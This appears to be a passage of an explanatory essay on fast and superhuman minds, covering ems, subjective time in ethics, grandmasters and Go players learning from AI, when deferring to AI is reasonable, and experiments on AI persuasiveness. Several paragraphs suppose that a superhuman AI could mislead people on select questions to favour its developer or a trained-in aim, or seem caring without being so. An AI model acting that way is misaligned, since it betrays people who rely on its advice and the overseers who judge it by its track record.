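Hanson himself argues that ems, or emulated human brains, would replace people in nearly every job because they are so similar to people. He also expected other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human-level ability when ems arrived. Language models have since advanced a great deal, while ems remain hypothetical, so the conclusions that depend on ems are doubtful as forecasts.

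### Following a faster society from outside

Hanson's humans live beside the ems and can still deal with them. Hutter considers people who watch a virtual society from outside as it speeds up. At first, they can record what happens and study it in slow motion, but they fall further behind. At a speed factor of 1,000, one day of recording takes 1,000 days to watch at a natural pace, so someone who watched without a break for a year would reach only the ninth hour.

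As the society speeds up, the recording equipment eventually also fails to keep up. Outsiders can then measure only rough statistical or physical properties, and Hutter doubts that they would still associate what they see with intelligence. To those inside, the outside world seems to slow down, and the people there look slower "but not dumber".

If the insiders slowed down to talk, people would depend on the insiders' summaries of events, much as they already depend on summaries to follow a foreign country. Losing the full recording may matter less than whether the insiders are willing to explain themselves and whether people can check what they are told.

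The danger to outsiders depends on where the society gets its computing power. If it makes better use of a fixed amount of matter, people can watch from a safe distance, even if it is fast. If it turns more and more matter into computers, it competes with people for resources, and might be dangerous even if it is slower. Hutter thinks that people could then only flee, and that the expansion would eventually catch up with them.

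### Whose year counts

If fast minds can have experiences, people must also decide whether to measure the length of good or bad treatment by the clock or by how long it feels to the mind. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011) discusses an upload, another word for an emulation, that runs 1,000 times faster than the original brain. A mug that falls from a table in 0.4 seconds would seem to the upload to take nearly seven minutes. Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose that when the length of an experience matters morally in itself, the subjective length counts. An hour of pain by the clock would then be as bad for this upload as about six weeks of similar pain for a person.

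*The Subject in Subjective Time* observes that this intuition is very strong when the two kinds of time differ greatly, although academic papers rarely discuss the distinction. Jason Schukraft examined it in a 2020 report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, as part of a comparison of animals' welfare. One piece of evidence is how fast a light can flicker before an animal sees it as steady. The pied flycatcher, a small bird, can detect up to 146 flashes a second, and the leatherback turtle up to 15. The bird may therefore have more moments of experience in each second. Schukraft estimated a 70% chance that species differ in this way enough to matter morally.

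He compared duration with intensity. If the same electric shock hurts one animal more than another, what matters is how bad the pain feels, not the voltage. Perhaps the felt length of a pain matters in the same way. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen replies in a forum post, *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, that the comparison supports a different conclusion. When someone touches a hot stove, the length of the pain matters more than the length of the contact, but we can measure both in clock time.

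Mogensen (2025) considers what felt duration might be. On one theory, an event feels longer when more conscious thoughts accompany it. But he sees no reason why a pain should be worse just because thoughts move faster during it. On another theory, experience consists of separate frames, like those of a film, and more frames make an event feel longer. If each frame is a short burst of pain, packing the bursts more closely could fill more of each second with pain. That would be worse, but only because the pain took up more clock time.

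Many people find a thought experiment about simulations more convincing. Suppose someone runs a simulated person's pain at twice the speed. The simulated person can't tell the difference, so it seems the pain must be equally bad. Mogensen answers with an example of two constant pains, one lasting a second and the other two seconds. Each instant $t$ of the first corresponds to the instant $2t$ of the second, and the two instants feel the same. In this sense, nobody could tell the two pains apart, yet the longer one is surely worse.

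A reader of his summary pointed out that slowing a processor's clock mainly lengthens the gaps between its steps. If the simulated person feels nothing during the gaps, the slower version contains no extra pain. This is a strong objection for digital minds, but it assumes that experience stops between steps, and nobody knows whether it does. A commenter on *Welfare and Felt Duration*, a forum page about Mogensen's paper, avoids the question by comparing two identical brains in which the same events occur, but twice as fast in one.

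Mogensen puts the chance of morally relevant differences between species at 10 to 30%. Even this much doubt leaves very fast minds with a lot of weight. Suppose there is a 20% chance that subjective time is what counts and an 80% chance that clock time is. On average, a year of experience at a factor of 1,000 then counts as

$$0.2 \times 1{,}000 + 0.8 \times 1 \approx 201$$

years. At Schukraft's 70%, it counts as about 700. This is only a rough calculation, because both estimates were about animals and philosophers disagree about whether to average over moral theories in this way.

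Suppose a court sentences a mind that runs 1,000 times as fast as a human to one calendar year of confinement. The prisoner would experience 1,000 years. If the court wants it to experience only one year, Bostrom and Yudkowsky's principle implies a sentence of less than nine hours. But if the court wants to protect the prisoner's human neighbours for a year, nine hours is far too short. The court could run the prisoner at human speed, so that it would experience one year during the calendar year. But if the prisoner's friends still ran 1,000 times as fast, they would experience 1,000 years without it.

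Calendar time often matters more than subjective time for a promise. If a mind promises to keep a company's secret for a year, the company needs its silence until a particular date, however long the wait seems to the mind. Subjective time still affects how hard the promise is to keep. Keeping a secret for 1,000 subjective years may be a heavy burden for an emulation with friends to talk to, but if its owner pauses it until the date, it keeps the promise without effort.

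## Learning from and deferring to deeper minds

People with enough patience can check a fast mind's work, but a deep mind may rely on an idea they don't have. They then have to learn the idea or take the answer on trust.

Most of the evidence on learning comes from chess and Go, where programs have played better than any person for years.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess players mostly learn from programs by asking about particular positions. The program gives the best move but not the idea behind it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for the ideas themselves inside DeepMind's program:

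1. From a given position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero preferred and several lines that it had considered and rejected.
2. They searched the network's internal activity for a simple pattern that was stronger along the preferred line, and treated it as a candidate concept.
3. They showed positions that used the concept to another program that didn't know it. They kept the concept only if these examples helped that program learn to play similar positions.
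4. They also required that the concept contain information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones.

In one position, White's queen and rooks are aimed at Black's weakened king, and most players would press the attack. AlphaZero instead moves the queen away to regroup on the other side of the board. This gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn such concepts. They solved a first set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then solved more puzzles. According to the 2023 preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, their scores rose by 42, 25, 16 and 6 percentage points.

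Each grandmaster worked on only 36 to 48 puzzles. If these were split equally among the study's three phases, each phase had 12 to 16, so a gain of 6 percentage points meant solving one more puzzle and a gain of 42 meant solving five or six more. All four grandmasters saw AlphaZero's moves, so the study can't show how much they would have improved through practice alone. Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary and a proof of concept.

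In the third step, the researchers kept only concepts that another program could learn from examples, which excluded any that were harder to teach. Their result is therefore good evidence that the best players could learn some of AlphaZero's knowledge, but it leaves open whether people are universal explainers.

### Go players after AlphaGo

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. The study used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice.

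The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. Ordinary moves improved by about 0.6 percentage points each. The study covers the first 60 moves of a game, 30 by each player, so the improvement adds up to roughly 18 points of winning chances against an opponent who hasn't improved.

Players also left familiar sequences earlier. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that created a sequence not found in the record of earlier games. These novel moves were about 0.6 points worse than other moves before 2016, but only about 0.1 points worse afterwards.

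Several checks suggest that players did more than memorise the programs' moves. About 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those moves improved too. So did moves after the 20th, by which point 99% of games have reached a sequence nobody has played before. Players also responded better when an opponent departed from the program's recommended line, where a memorised sequence would not help.

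The timing alone doesn't prove that the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a natural experiment that makes it much more likely that they did. Go players serving in the Korean army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, studied a different change. They measured how strongly the unsettled parts of the board are connected, meaning how far a single move can affect several of them at once. Professionals since 2016 have kept more of these connections open than their predecessors did, coming close to the level of a superhuman program. But the rise began after 2008, when only much weaker programs were available, so AlphaGo can't have started it. People still make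 more errors as fights accumulate, while the programs' error rates seem to stay low. Professionals have apparently learned to enter more complex positions without learning to handle them as well as a machine.

The effect is harder to find in chess. Bilalić and colleagues analysed 11.6 million decisions by elite players and found mostly steady improvement over four decades, with no significant jump after programs like AlphaZero appeared. Magnus Carlsen said in 2019 that AlphaZero had made his style of play very different, but a different style doesn't necessarily mean better moves. Chess players had already been learning from very strong programs for about twenty years, so they may have had less left to gain.

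### Why games are a favourable case

A Go player who tries a new idea knows the result within hours and can check every move with a program immediately. Playing ten quick practice games a day gives the player 3,650 results a year. A finance minister who tries a new kind of tax may wait five years for one result, and won't know how much of it the tax caused. Games also have fixed rules and an agreed aim, and the players in these studies were experts with strong reasons to learn.

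*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) tested teaching outside games. It trained people on electrical circuits, then tested whether they could apply the same strategy in two related subjects. The strategy was to choose the most informative examples to learn from. The study compared people who taught themselves with people who received explanations from a language model or from experts. According to its full title, the model's explanations "do not yet suffice" for teaching the strategy.

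A model might teach better if it adapted to the learner. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that a language model could work out what a chess player already understands, set puzzles just beyond it, and answer questions as a good tutor would. This is still a proposal, but *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) suggests a sensible test. People who have learned something from a machine should be able to solve problems, make predictions or design experiments that they couldn't before, not just feel better informed.

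### When deferring is reasonable

People can't learn everything a machine knows, even if all of it is teachable, so they will often have to decide whether to accept an answer they don't understand. Suppose a person gets 70% of a certain kind of yes-or-no question right, a machine gets 95% right, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the probability that the machine is right is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.3}{0.95 \times 0.3 + 0.05 \times 0.7} \approx 89\%$$

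The person should normally accept the machine's answer, even if their own still seems more convincing. But this depends on knowing the 95% figure, and on the machine having no reason to mislead them about this question.

People can estimate a machine's error rate from its track record. If it answers 300 test questions without a mistake, its error rate on questions of that kind is probably below 1%. But people can only mark questions whose answers they can find out, and a machine that is excellent at those could still be poor at the ones for which people most need it.

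Independent checks help because they don't rely on the machine's reputation. A machine-checked proof is the clearest example, but people can also check outcomes. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieved pain, which was reasonable because patients felt better. People could likewise test a machine-designed drug even if they didn't understand its design.

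Interests matter because an accurate adviser can still give bad advice on purpose. A broker who is right about 300 companies may lie about the one whose shares he wants to sell. A machine's answers could favour its developer, or an aim it acquired in training, on the few questions that affect either one. Its record on neutral questions would then be a misleading guide to those answers.

People already rely on experts they can't assess. A patient who knows no medicine can trust a surgeon because other surgeons examined her, because rivals would gain by exposing her mistakes, and because she could lose her licence. The patient doesn't understand the operation, but somebody does. When no human expert can assess an answer, some of these supports weaken:

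| Support | Human expert | Machine beyond all human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Track record | Covers cases much like the next one | May cover only easier questions |
| Other experts | Can repeat the work and find mistakes | Only other machines can, and they may share its errors |
| Explanation | Colleagues can judge it | A wrong one may be just as convincing |
| Interests | Law, reputation and shared human needs | Depends on training and on the developer |
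| Visible results | Available when results come soon enough | The same |

When people can't follow a machine's reasoning, visible results are the best check they have left on its advice. The case for deferring is therefore stronger when they can try the advice on a small scale and reverse it if it fails. For example, a city can test a machine's traffic plan on one street. Deferring is much harder to justify for a decision that people can make only once, especially if they won't see the result for decades.

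In 1993, Vinge raised the related worry that decision-support programs might be too much like oracles. He thought users should guide the program as well as receive information from it. This is good advice when the user knows something the program doesn't, such as what they want. But when the program is more accurate on matters of fact, a user who often overrules it will make the results worse.

### What made AI more persuasive than experts

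People sometimes defer because a good persuader has led them to agree, rather than because they have weighed the evidence. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and elsewhere, compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

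In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight paid hours, and could win up to £1,000.

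| Persuader | Shift in agreement, compared with a chat about something else |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Conversations with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

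The AI's messages averaged 294 words and took under a second to write, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore added a version of the AI that roughly matched the debaters' message length and writing time. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, give or take about 1.7 points.

The AI's lead therefore came mainly from how much it could write in the time available. If its arguments had been much better than the debaters', it should have stayed ahead at equal length and speed. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it can't separate their effects, but speed probably matters mostly because it allows longer replies.

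Hackenburg and colleagues think persuasiveness depends mainly on the number of factual claims a persuader makes. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. But their figures imply that the coached debaters, who were as persuasive as the restricted AI, made fewer than five claims per conversation. The number of claims therefore can't be the whole explanation, and no experiment varied it while keeping everything else fixed.

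In the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at each point in their old conversations. They then made more claims, but their one-point gain in persuasiveness could have been chance. In the chess study, a grandmaster could learn some of the ideas behind AlphaZero's advantage, but no debater can learn to write 294 words in a second.

Participants were poor judges of accuracy. Their suspicion that a persuader had made things up had almost no relation to the share of its claims that were false, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. So feeling convinced is a weak reason to defer to a machine. A person can reduce its advantage by asking for its three best arguments and checking them before replying. This would work less well against a machine whose arguments were also deeper than anyone else's.

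Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. But the effect might not have time to fade in people who talk to an AI every day. The conversations were also between strangers and by text, and canvassers may do better face to face or with people who already trust them.

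### Whether reliance weakens people's own thinking

Using a machine's reasoning could improve a person's own reasoning, as it seems to have done in Go, or replace it. Go professionals have an unusual reason to learn, because they must play tournament games without a machine's help. An office worker who can consult an AI all day has much less reason to remember how it reached an answer.

Bilalić and colleagues cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which AI help made people over 25% faster at realistic business tasks and raised the rated quality of their work by more than 40%. On tasks beyond the AI's abilities, people sometimes did worse with it than without, which suggests that they accepted answers they should have questioned. In a caption-writing contest described in *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026), people with AI help produced more ideas with less effort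 and felt less ownership of them.

These results show that people may think less when a machine helps, but not that they become worse at thinking. To test that, researchers would have to take the AI away after months of use and compare people's reasoning with that of similar people who never had it. They would also need to separate people who attempted each problem before looking at the AI's answer from those who copied it. Of the studies here, the Korean army comparison comes closest to such a test, and it favours access to AI, but it concerns professionals who used programs for training.

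People might also come to think more alike. In a survey that *Mixture of Masters* (2026) reports, 60% of chess experts agreed that heavy reliance on AI had flattened differences in style. The survey measured opinion, and the historical record in Go is less clear. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* found that openings changed only briefly and modestly after AlphaGo, by historical standards. The variety of openings had peaked in the early 1980s and was already declining before superhuman programs existed, so AI can't be the only cause of the decline.

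### Fellow-feeling across a gap in depth

People who depend on a deeper mind would also want to know whether it could care about them. Vinge asked a similar question about a person who lives indefinitely. The person's mind would have to keep growing to avoid repeating itself, and Vinge wondered what fellow-feeling it could have, once it had become great enough, for the person it once was.

Vinge's example should be the easiest case, because the later mind contains everything the earlier one had. It would remember being afraid of death or missing a friend. A machine that had never been human would have no such memories, and might know human grief only as a biologist knows a bat's echolocation. Vinge hoped that people would become their own successors, and that knowing their roots would temper any injustice. He hoped that people who stayed as they were would be treated kindly, perhaps while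 appearing to be the masters.

A deeper mind could understand people better than they understand one another. An adult often knows why a small child is crying when another child doesn't, and a vet can recognise pain that a dog's companions ignore. Vinge was hopeful about minds that could communicate far more fully than people do, since they might truly know one another. He also thought that a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one that evolved through deadly competition.

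Understanding people makes it easier to care for them well, but doesn't guarantee caring about them. A swindler may understand a lonely person very well. Participants in the donation experiment rated the AI as more empathetic than the professional canvassers, but it had been instructed to raise money, and the ratings measured only how empathetic it seemed. A deeper mind could probably seem caring whether or not it was, so its actions when kindness required a sacrifice would be better evidence of whether it cared.
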